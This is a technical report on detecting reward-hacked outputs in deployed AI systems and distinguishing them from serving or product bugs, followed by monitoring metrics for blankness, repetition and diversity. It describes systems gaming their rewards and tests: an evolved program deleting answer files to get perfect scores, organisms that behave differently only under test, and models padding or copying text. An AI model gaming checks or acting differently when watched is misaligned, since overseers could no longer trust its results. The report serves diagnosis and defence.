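# Detecting reward-hacked outputs in deployed AI systems when they look like ordinary software failures

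## Reward hacking and the parts of a deployed AI system

Reward hacking is a fault that training can leave in an AI system. Developers train the system to raise a score that only roughly captures what they want, and the system learns behaviour that scores well without doing the job. In a finished product, this behaviour can be hard to recognise because it may look like any other software failure, such as a blank reply, a sentence repeated over and over, a garbled image, or a feed stuck on one kind of video. Conversely, a server error can make a sound model look as though it has got worse.

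A chatbot can return a blank reply because of an outage, but it can also do so when every server is healthy. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) reports that on June 17, 2024, during wider problems at ChatGPT, a recent code change led to replies that "appeared to be successful but were usually empty". Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, covers replies in which the model ends its turn after two or three tokens (the word-pieces a language model reads and writes) without producing any content. The response is still marked as a success. The usual cause is how the developer's program lays out the conversation, and sending the same thing again does not help. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* warns that a model that reasons privately before it answers can also use up its token allowance before the first visible word, in which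 case the remedy is a larger allowance.

A reply that starts in English and drifts into another language is just as ambiguous. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers put Thai and Chinese characters into answers to English questions, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Two months later, Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that answers from OpenAI's coding agent Codex had switched language mid-sentence, in one example to Korean. The cause was a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may pick, and it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

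Training can produce similar text without any software error. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduced M-Thinker, a method that trains a small model to reason in languages such as Thai. Part of the score came from a language detector that gave each response as a whole a single yes or no, and part came from a stronger model that judged how well the reasoning matched across languages. The trained model often wrote a mixture of Thai, Chinese and English, with enough Thai to pass the detector.

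That case comes from an experiment, and from the model's reasoning rather than its final answer. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models mix languages mostly while they reason and tend to answer in the language of the question. If a commercial chatbot gives a final answer partly in another language, that is therefore weak evidence of a software fault.

### Training with a reward

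A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the relevant stage of training, reinforcement learning. Developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, and rate them. The rating is the reward. They then update the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

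People cannot read every response, so the rating has to come from another source. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses, an AI judge, and a program that checks something definite, such as whether code passes its tests. All three supply a proxy, a measurable score used in place of what people want. For example, clicks are a proxy for interest, and a thumbs-up is a proxy for having helped.

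Rewarding only the real goal often provides no usable training signal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, describes this problem in NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back up. Agents succeed too rarely to learn from a reward for success alone, so researchers commonly reward the game score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters there. The score was a reasonable guide to progress until it became the training target, a pattern known as Goodhart's Law.

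### A strict definition and a looser one

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Researchers draw the boundary in different places, and the strictest line comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J_proxy for the total a way of behaving earns from the proxy, and J_true for what it earns by the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two ways of behaving, A and B, such that

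J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

Moving from A to B raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 points and is worth 2. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, it may never clean the kitchen, but the proxy is safe in this sense because no change that earns the robot more points leaves the owner with fewer clean rooms.

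This is a very demanding test for real systems. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose among its actions at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two rates all behaviour equally. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this condition too restrictive, and also points out that a worse result is not enough to define reward hacking. Training a system on the exact opposite of the true objective would make the real result worse, but that is arguably not reward hacking, because the score was never a sensible proxy.

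Everyday use of the term is looser and also covers a model that faithfully follows a badly chosen reward. Dharna and colleagues call reward hacking an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and they note that the agent is often optimising the objective exactly as written. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows how this can happen without the model cheating. Training rewarded a small model for its results on mathematics problems, but the reward did not cover its choice of language. Responses that mixed languages scored higher on average than responses in one language, so training made mixing more likely, and its rate rose from 25% to 100% over the run.

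From here on, this report uses "reward hacking" in the looser sense. The operator of a live system sees bad output and may find a reward that favoured it. The repair is usually the same whether or not that reward also fails the strict test.

The repair depends on where the loophole is. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards, which developers must rewrite, from training environments with bugs or missing constraints, which developers must fix. They acknowledge that the line between the two is fuzzy. One project had both problems. Agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, so they let the enemies' shields regrow and damaged them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents broke the simulator.

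Reward hacking can produce degenerate output, meaning output of little or no use to the recipient, such as blank, repetitive or near-identical results. It can also lead to collapse, in which a system's outputs narrow to a few patterns. In a well-known example of collapse, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

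### The path of one request

A chatbot's reply depends on other software besides the model. The user's text first goes to the app and the program behind it, which add material the user does not see: standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories, descriptions of tools, and settings such as how long to reason. An error at this stage changes the model's input. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one such error in the company's coding agent. In March 2026, engineers shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The model continued without the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

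Another layer of software turns the request into tokens and sends them to a server, and it can introduce small changes. When Tibo and the Codex team compared the tokens produced by several months of software versions, they found two extra newline characters around the section on tools and judged them harmless. The choice of server also matters. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chip, with separate pools of servers for short and very long inputs, so two people who type the same question may get answers from different equipment.

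On the server, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token, based on all the tokens so far. Separate code then draws a token at random. Anthropic limits the draw to the most likely tokens, whose combined probability reaches a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999. For example, if the next word is "hello" with probability 0.95, "hi" with 0.045 and a Thai greeting with 0.00001, a threshold of 0.99 excludes the Thai greeting because the first two already add up to 0.995. The code adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that ends its turn or the reply reaches a limit.

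So a Thai word in an English answer could have three causes on the server. Training may have given the weights a tendency to produce it, an arithmetic error may have produced probabilities that no longer reflect the weights, or the code that selects tokens may have failed. In Anthropic's case, a performance optimisation occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024 for a similar reason. OpenAI (2024) traced the problem to low-level routines that returned incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips, so that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers".

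After the model responds, software converts its tokens into text, separates the private reasoning from the answer and displays the result. This stage can also produce blank replies. When a safety filter stops a reply, Anthropic's service returns a success code rather than an error. An app that checks only for errors and displays whatever text it receives could then show the user an empty box.

### Serving, product-layer and learned faults

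The path gives three places for a fault to sit.

- A **serving fault** is an error in the hardware or software that runs the model, with the weights unchanged. Anthropic's Thai characters and the Codex language switch belong here.
- A **product-layer fault** is an error in what surrounds the model, such as its standing instructions, memory handling or display. The bug that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning is one.
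- A **learned fault** is unwanted behaviour in the weights themselves.

Other kinds of training also cause faults, so a learned fault can be attributed to the reward only once someone has traced it there. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a small model on worked examples, without a reward. It repeated itself so severely in Japanese that its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems was 0.6%, compared with 54.5% in French.

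Some cases fit more than one category. Claude gives blank replies after a tool result because the developer's program has put user text after every tool result, and the model continues the pattern by ending its turn. The tendency to continue the pattern is in the weights, but the product triggers it. It seems most useful to classify such a case by where the fix works, which here is the product.

Sorting faults matters in practice because different faults need different repairs. A restart can clear a fault in a server's temporary state, and a patch or a reverted setting can clear most of the rest. Anthropic ended its 2025 serving faults by correcting the routing of requests and withdrawing or replacing faulty code. It dealt with the later Claude Code complaints by reverting two changes and patching a third. None of these repairs required retraining. A learned fault remains after such repairs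 because it is in the model's weights, which every restarted server loads again. A lasting fix requires changing the weights through further training or returning users to the previous version of the model, which is called a rollback.

New standing instructions can temporarily hide a learned fault. In April 2025, OpenAI used them to reduce ChatGPT's flattery before a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The next model's weights may also carry the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a tendency to mention goblins to a reward, but the tendency reappeared in a model whose training had started before anyone found the cause.

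A successful rollback does not always identify the fault, because one release can change several parts at once. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic shipped a new model, Opus 4.7, together with an instruction for Claude Code to keep its replies short. Withdrawing both would not have shown which of them had made its code worse. Anthropic's engineers instead removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a 3% drop for both the new model and its predecessor, and the engineers removed the instruction.

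## How training for a score produces outputs that look broken

Reward training can turn an output that a model almost never produces into one that it produces most of the time. A language model gives some probability to every possible reply, including a blank one and a single word repeated up to the length limit, though before reward training hardly any user sees these. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so mistakenly giving a rare reply too high a reward can make it the usual one.

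### The effect of a reward on probabilities

Developers commonly combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write p_old(y) for the starting model's probability of producing an output y, q(y) for the probability in the model under training, and r(y) for the reward. Training tries to raise the average of

r(y) − β log( q(y) / p_old(y) )

over the outputs that the model writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the cost of that movement. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this method in an early OpenAI experiment on training language models with people's choices. They give the best possible result as

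p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula for p_new to isolate the reward gives r(y) = β log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this into the training objective cancels p_old and leaves β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p_new). The first term is constant, and the KL divergence is zero when q and p_new are identical and positive otherwise, so only p_new maximizes the objective.

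Suppose a model can give either of two good answers to a question, or a blank reply. Each good answer earns a reward of 1. The blank reply should earn 0, but a flaw in the reward gives it 2.

| Output | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer A | 70% | 1 | 69.9% | 3.0% |
| Good answer B | 29.9% | 1 | 29.8% | 1.3% |
| Blank reply | 0.1% | 2 | 0.3% | 95.7% |

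The blank reply is still rare at β = 1 but makes up about 96% of the output at β = 0.1. Switching entirely to the blank reply would add 1 to the reward and incur a penalty of β × log(1/0.001), or 6.9β. This penalty outweighs the gain at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is only 0.69. The blank reply passes half of all output when β falls to about 0.145, so a fairly small change to one training setting can turn a working model into one that returns almost nothing but blank replies.

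The formula depends only on the ratio of r to β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to a variance of 1 on the starting model's text, then used a β of 0.1 for summarizing news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The stronger setting in the example is therefore not extreme. Dymetman notes that some recent training methods drop the penalty.

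Real training may stop well short of this end point. The models that Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million continuations were still significantly short of the optimum. Training can also reward only the replies a model writes, and a model writes a reply with a probability of 0.001 about once in a thousand tries. The formula is therefore better for predicting the direction in which training pushes a model than how far a particular model has moved.

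### How good answers disappear

The probabilities of the two good answers in the example shrink together because both earn the same reward, so A stays 2.3 times as likely as B at every β. Unequal rewards have a much larger effect because a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability, as *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) explains. If A earned 1.1 and B earned 1, the difference would multiply A's lead by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

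They conclude that the loss of variety comes from the objective itself, whichever algorithm is used. Their remedy is to raise the reward for rare good answers until these are as likely as the common ones. In the example, B would need a reward of about 1.085 at β = 0.1. In their tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, this increased variety without lowering quality.

A real model can stop giving some good answers even when all of them earn the same reward. Dymetman studies rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that gives a hundred different correct answers. With a small penalty, the formula would keep the correct answers in their old proportions, but a real network can usually only approximate the formula.

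His toy example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate model keeps the correct answers in their old proportions and is right 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single correct answer and is right 98% of the time. The second candidate scores higher when β is below about 0.06, although it has lost most of the variety.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward. On that account, the penalty only opposes the pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes the process in single training steps. Reinforcing an answer that the model happened to write lowers the probability of every other answer, including reasonable alternatives. Common answers come up more often, so their probability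 also rises more often.

This kind of collapse can look like an improvement. According to Dymetman, models trained on right-or-wrong rewards often become more accurate on a single try but solve fewer problems over many tries, sometimes fewer than the starting model. A test that takes one answer per question won't show the loss, so measuring variety requires several answers to the same question.

### Nonsense and fluent bad text

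The p_old factor keeps a trained model writing ordinary language. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue book passages in a positive tone, using the score from a sentiment-rating program as the reward. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily", and two samples for the same passage contained the same nonsense. The model also wrote nonsense when they replaced the penalty with a bonus for randomness. A user would struggle to tell such text from the garbled ChatGPT replies of February 2024, which came from faulty arithmetic on graphics chips.

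The same project also produced a model that wrote fluent text while pursuing the lowest possible ratings, after a change to the training code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model continued to write natural language. In effect, the reward factor became exp(−r/β). The instructions told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only when training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to halt training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line.

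The cause in that case was an ordinary software bug, but it was in the training code, and it left a learned fault.

### Distorted images and still videos

The clearest evidence that different rewards cause different visible faults comes from image generators. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four reward set-ups.

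- Human Preference Score (HPS) is a model fitted to people's choices between images. Training on it produced striking, oversaturated colours and less accurate objects. Several measures of quality began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.
- Grounding DINO is an object detector, which the researchers used to check that the things named in the prompt appeared in the picture. Training on it produced simple scenes built around a central object.
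- ORM is a model that reads both text and images and judges whether a picture matches its prompt. It led to similarly simple scenes and less variety.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures remained oversaturated and unrealistic.

All four set-ups produced misshapen objects, including duplicated limbs, impossibly shaped tennis rackets, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

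To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean picture and a visibly faulty one, and compared their scores. HPS rated the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. Two other measures of image quality rated the faulty picture higher more often than not. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. When two pictures tie, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both, so training does not discourage the faulty one.

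Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is an additional score. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, whether each image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers refined the question without retraining the model. They started with a one-line version and about 200 example images, used a language model to analyse the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that best separated clean from faulty images. The final question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward rated the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs.

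They then added it to the four set-ups and to a fifth, T2I-R1, which already combined several rewards. GPT-4o rated the realism of the resulting images on a set of test prompts called WISE.

| Reward in training | Small model, reward alone | Small model, with ArtifactReward | Large model, reward alone | Large model, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.3550 | – | 0.5470 | – |
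| HPS | 0.4515 | 0.5760 | 0.4745 | 0.6605 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 | 0.5550 | 0.5170 | 0.6295 |
| ORM | 0.4750 | 0.5600 | 0.5800 | 0.6355 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.4805 | 0.5765 | 0.5697 | 0.6470 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.4945 | 0.5580 | 0.5925 | 0.6450 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, but the pictures often became less attractive. For the small model trained on HPS, the aesthetic rating fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470.

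The first column shows that every reward made the small model's pictures more realistic than before, even with the artefacts, which makes it harder to call those results reward hacking. The large model trained on HPS is a clearer case, because its aesthetic rating rose from 0.5528 to 0.6530 while its realism fell below that of the starting model. ArtifactReward is also a proxy. It gave the faulty picture the higher score in 39 pairs, so longer training against it might well exploit those mistakes.

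Generated videos can degrade within a few training steps. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained against a fixed reward model began to blur at around step 15, developed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. In a second run, the researchers also trained the generator on example videos to anchor it. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. At step 500, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones.

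A video clip that barely moves may still get a high reward. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) reports that applying a still-image reward to randomly chosen video frames cut motion by more than 10 percentage points, probably because the reward did not measure movement between frames. A reward for keeping a person's face consistent can have a similar effect. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) describes faces that stay rigidly close to the first frame and lose their normal expressions.

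Ordinary faults can produce many of the same pictures. Software that reads colour channels in the wrong order shifts every colour, and a stalled player shows a still frame. A numerical error in the step that turns the model's output into pixels can leave blotches or a black square. Duplicated limbs are harder to blame on display software, because it has no step that draws an arm. But a weak image model can draw extra limbs without any reward training, so they do not prove a reward fault.

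### Blank and cut-off text

A reward that only counts errors can give an empty output a perfect score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs. One account involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty code by making random changes, scoring each version by the number of tests it passes and copying the best ones. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In a product, the empty list would look like missing data or a failed database query.

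Evolution of this kind selects for a score, as training does, but it does not train a neural network's weights. Modern image models show the same result. Wang and colleagues list blank images among the effects of optimizing a reward too strongly.

Rewards can also influence where a text stops. In their experiments on continuing stories, Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between the 16th and 24th token, so that raters would see complete sentences. This penalty encourages a model to end a sentence early. If the rule were left in the reward for a product with longer replies, users might mistake the result for a timeout.

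Models can also produce blank text for reasons unrelated to a reward. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) studied a model that translated English news into German. Translation systems usually use beam search, which extends a few promising beginnings of a sentence and drops the rest. They instead used exact search, which always finds the output to which the model assigns the highest probability. That output was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences. Beam search with ten candidates returned no empty translations because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

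Short translations tend to be more probable because a translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.6, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.00004. An empty translation needs only one token, the end marker, so it is more probable than that sentence if the marker has a probability of 0.0001 at the start. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger model this happened less often, but the empty translation was still the most probable one for 25.8% of sentences.

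These blanks come from search over a model's probabilities and involve no reward. An engineer who widens the search to improve quality could therefore get shorter translations from the same weights. Stahlberg and Byrne saw translation scores drop with very wide beams for this reason. Timeouts, token limits and outages that return a success code, such as ChatGPT's in June 2024, are other causes to consider before blaming training.

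### Repetition, copying and stuck processes

Repetition can earn reward when a longer answer looks more thorough. Human raters tend to prefer long answers, and a reward model fitted to their choices learns that preference. Wang and colleagues describe models that learn to pad their answers with repeated statements and empty phrases. In a newer version of the problem, models that reason before answering may repeat a thought, or repeatedly correct themselves to no purpose, because the reward favours text that looks like careful reasoning. If the product hides the reasoning, the user notices only a long wait.

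A stuck server process causes the same wait. Software that misses the model's end marker can let a reply continue past its intended end, and a program that keeps resending a failed request can display the same paragraph several times. Lost memory can also cause repetition, as it did in Claude Code in March 2026.

A model can also learn to repeat the user's text. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues copied whole sentences 98% of the time from news articles and 71% of the time from Reddit posts. Human raters preferred the results to summaries written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and copied text is quick to check. The researchers also found 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate. An app that shows the first lines of an article when its summariser fails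 would produce nearly the same output.

### Programs that hang, crash or delete files

When the trained system writes or controls software, its output can include actual hangs and crashes. Lehman and colleagues report another GenProg experiment, in which researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time. An engineer would probably suspect a deadlock, in which processes wait for each other and none can continue.

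A third experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and because the scoring code gave full marks whenever a file was missing, every other program then scored perfectly too. From outside, this looks like a storage failure that has disabled the tests, and the program responsible is hard to identify because all the scores improved together.

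In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by making its opening move extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

Behaviour can also differ between a test and normal use. Charles Ofria, who studied evolving digital organisms, tried to remove any that copied themselves faster than their parents. He measured their speed in a separate test environment that always supplied the same inputs. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, and kept getting faster everywhere else. An engineer who saw a program sit idle only in the test environment would normally suspect the test set-up, and the fixed inputs were part of the cause here.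 Modern coding agents can leave less obvious shortcuts in their code, which later appear as ordinary bugs.

### Symptoms and possible causes

Each symptom below has at least one possible cause in training and at least one in ordinary software. Several of the software causes, including those for images and lost files, are common engineering errors rather than examples from published incidents.

| Symptom | Possible reward cause | Possible software cause |
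|---|---|---|
| Garish or oversaturated images | Reward for visual appeal | Wrong colour-channel order; faulty colour conversion |
| Duplicated limbs or misshapen objects | Reward that scores clean and distorted images alike | Arithmetic error while the model runs |
| Blurred or grid-patterned video | Long training against a fixed reward model | Compression or decoding error |
| Video with little motion | Reward that judges still frames or a constant face | Stalled player; repeated frames |
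| Blank reply | Reward that counts only errors | Outage reported as success; exhausted token allowance; search that finds an empty output |
| Text that stops early | Reward tied to where a text ends | Timeout; length limit; wider search |
| Nonsense words | Reward training without a penalty for leaving the starting model | Faulty arithmetic on a graphics chip |
| Fluent but offensive text | Reward with its sign reversed | Wrong model version or standing instructions |
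| Padding, loops or a very long wait | Reward that favours length or visible reasoning | Missed end marker; repeated requests; lost memory of earlier steps |
| The user's text copied back | Ratings that penalise errors but not copying | Fallback that displays the source text |
| Program that never finishes | Limit on processor time that ignores sleeping | Deadlock; wait for a service that does not answer |
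| Crash from lack of memory | Score that counts an opponent's crash as a win | Memory leak; oversized input |
| Missing files and sudden perfect test scores | Scoring code that gives full marks when a file is absent | Storage failure; wrong file path |

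## Measuring emptiness, repetition and loss of variety

Blank replies, loops and cut-off text all change simple counts that an operator can take from every reply with very little computation. The operator has to compare each count with the system's baseline, its recent normal values. It also helps to keep separate counts for each slice, a part of the traffic such as one language, app version or server type. If Thai makes up 0.5% of a chatbot's traffic and every Thai reply comes back blank, the overall share of blank replies rises by only half a percentage point.

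### Counts for every reply

The easiest measure to compute is the share of replies that are empty. It should be based on what the user sees, after software has removed spaces, line breaks and private reasoning. Counting success codes isn't enough, because the system can return one with a blank reply. For an image generator, the equivalent of an empty reply is a picture in which nearly every pixel has the same colour.

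Software that runs a model usually records why each reply ended, such as whether the model produced its end marker, reached the length limit, called a tool or triggered a safety filter. A rise in replies that reach the limit suggests loops or a missed end marker. A rise in short replies with a normal ending suggests the model is producing the marker early, because of its training or a change in its input.

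Operators need to track percentiles of reply length as well as the average. Suppose 1,000 replies are normally 200 words long, and a fault leaves 20 of them blank and makes another 20 loop until they reach 400 words. The average is still 200, but the 1st percentile drops to 0 and the 99th rises to 400. The median is useful for detecting slower changes. Wang and colleagues list excessive length, formatting tricks and high-contrast image artefacts among the surface features that reward training tends to amplify. An operator can therefore also log the number of headings and bullet points in each reply, and the contrast and colour saturation of each image.

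An operator can find unexpected characters with a simple lookup, because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, also assigns each letter to a script. For example, the operator can count Thai letters in replies to English questions, excluding requests for translation. The replacement character, a question mark in a black diamond, is worth counting separately because software inserts it when it cannot decode text. Broken formats also have yes-or-no tests, such as whether structured data loads and whether a code block is closed.

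Compression programs shorten text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so compressed size divided by original size is a quick measure of repetition in any language. A sentence repeated a hundred times shrinks to a few percent of its size, while a few pages of ordinary prose might shrink to around half. Very short replies hardly compress, so this ratio is only comparable between replies of similar length. Compressing a whole batch together also detects passages that different replies share, although the common gzip format finds matches only within the previous 32 kilobytes.

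### Variety of wording

A more exact measure of repetition is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. The nonsense phrase "flowed instantly easily easily easily", from the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, has three different words out of five, so its distinct-1 is 0.6. It has three different two-word sequences out of four, so its distinct-2 is 0.75. A low value indicates a loop when the measure is computed on one reply, or phrases that many replies share when it is computed across a batch.

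Distinct-n falls as text gets longer, even when nothing else changes. Imagine drawing words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. A text of 100 words would contain about 95 different ones, for a score of 0.95, and a text of 1,000 words would contain about 632, for a score of 0.63. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used an adjusted version that divides the number of different sequences by the number expected from random drawing,

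V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the number of sequences in the text. Both imaginary texts then score about 1. Even so, they warn that most variety measures depend on length, which matters because reward-trained models tend to write longer replies.

### Variety of content

To measure variety of content, an operator can sort replies into clusters, such as topics, and calculate how evenly the replies are spread. If p_i is the share of replies in cluster i, the Shannon entropy in bits is

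H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and 2^H is the effective number of clusters, meaning the number of equally common clusters that would have the same entropy.

If 1,000 replies are spread evenly over ten clusters, each cluster contributes 0.332 bits, so the entropy is 3.32 bits and the effective number of clusters is ten. If 910 replies instead fall into one cluster and 10 into each of the others, the large cluster contributes 0.124 bits and the nine small ones 0.066 bits each. The entropy is then 0.72 bits and the effective number about 1.6, although a simple count of clusters would still be ten.

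A cluster-based measure of variety depends heavily on how the operator draws the clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 chatbots for metaphors on twelve topics and ran three clustering methods on the replies. Depending on the topic, one method found 22 to 41 clusters, another 6 to 17 and the last 4 to 23. The practical solution is to define the clusters during a normal period, assign later replies to those same clusters, and count the replies that fit none, since a new kind of degenerate output may well be among them.

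Clusters are unnecessary if software can measure how close any two replies are in meaning. An embedding model turns a text or image into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that items with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For n replies with embeddings e_1 to e_n, the mean similarity is

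2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ cos(e_i, e_j)

over all pairs. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 replies, but nobody has to compare them one by one. If every embedding has length 1, adding all of them together and squaring the length of the sum gives a number S, and the mean similarity is (S − n) / (n(n − 1)).

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to calculate an effective number of different items. The operator puts the similarities in an n-by-n table with 1s on the diagonal, divides it by n, and finds its eigenvalues λ_i, which add up to 1 and measure how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is

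exp( −Σ λ_i ln λ_i ).

*The Vendi Score* (2022) proves that the score equals n for n completely dissimilar items and 1 for identical ones. If items are identical within groups and completely dissimilar across them, the score equals the effective number of groups. Two replies score 2 if their similarity is 0 and 1.53 if it is 0.7. The calculation stays manageable for large batches because a much smaller table, with one row for each number in an embedding, has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

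The table below applies these measures to the two sets of 1,000 replies. The rows based on embeddings use an assumed similarity of 0.9 between replies in the same cluster and 0.7 between replies in different clusters.

| Measure | Ten even clusters | 910 replies in one cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters present | 10 | 10 |
| Share of the largest cluster | 10% | 91% |
| Shannon entropy | 3.32 bits | 0.72 bits |
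| Effective clusters | 10 | 1.6 |
| Mean similarity | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Vendi score | 6.4 | 3.3 |

A severe collapse changes the mean similarity by only 0.15. It roughly halves the Vendi score, but the score is not close to the effective number of clusters either before or after the collapse. This is because small differences within a cluster also raise the score, and differences between clusters add less to it when the embedding model places those clusters close together.

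### Choosing a measure

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how 21 embedding-based measures respond to three properties of a dataset: how many kinds of item it contains, how evenly the items are spread across those kinds, and how different the kinds are from each other. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which only one property changed at a time, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure responded to only one property, so a lower score alone does not show which property has declined.

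They advise against mean pairwise distance, the counterpart of mean similarity, although it is the most common choice. Its average correlation with the correct ranking was about half as high on real text as on simulated data, and its strengths changed with the embedding model. Graph Entropy, calculated from a network that links the embeddings, did best on real text, with an average correlation of 0.88. The Vendi score, their second choice for general use, reached 0.77.

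The test sentences came from 10 to 50 topics, a much wider spread than replies to a single prompt, and the test concerned only the order of the scores. For a live system, it seems reasonable to keep mean similarity as a quick check and add the Vendi score and the share of outputs in the largest cluster. The operator needs to keep the embedding model fixed, since replacing it can change every score.

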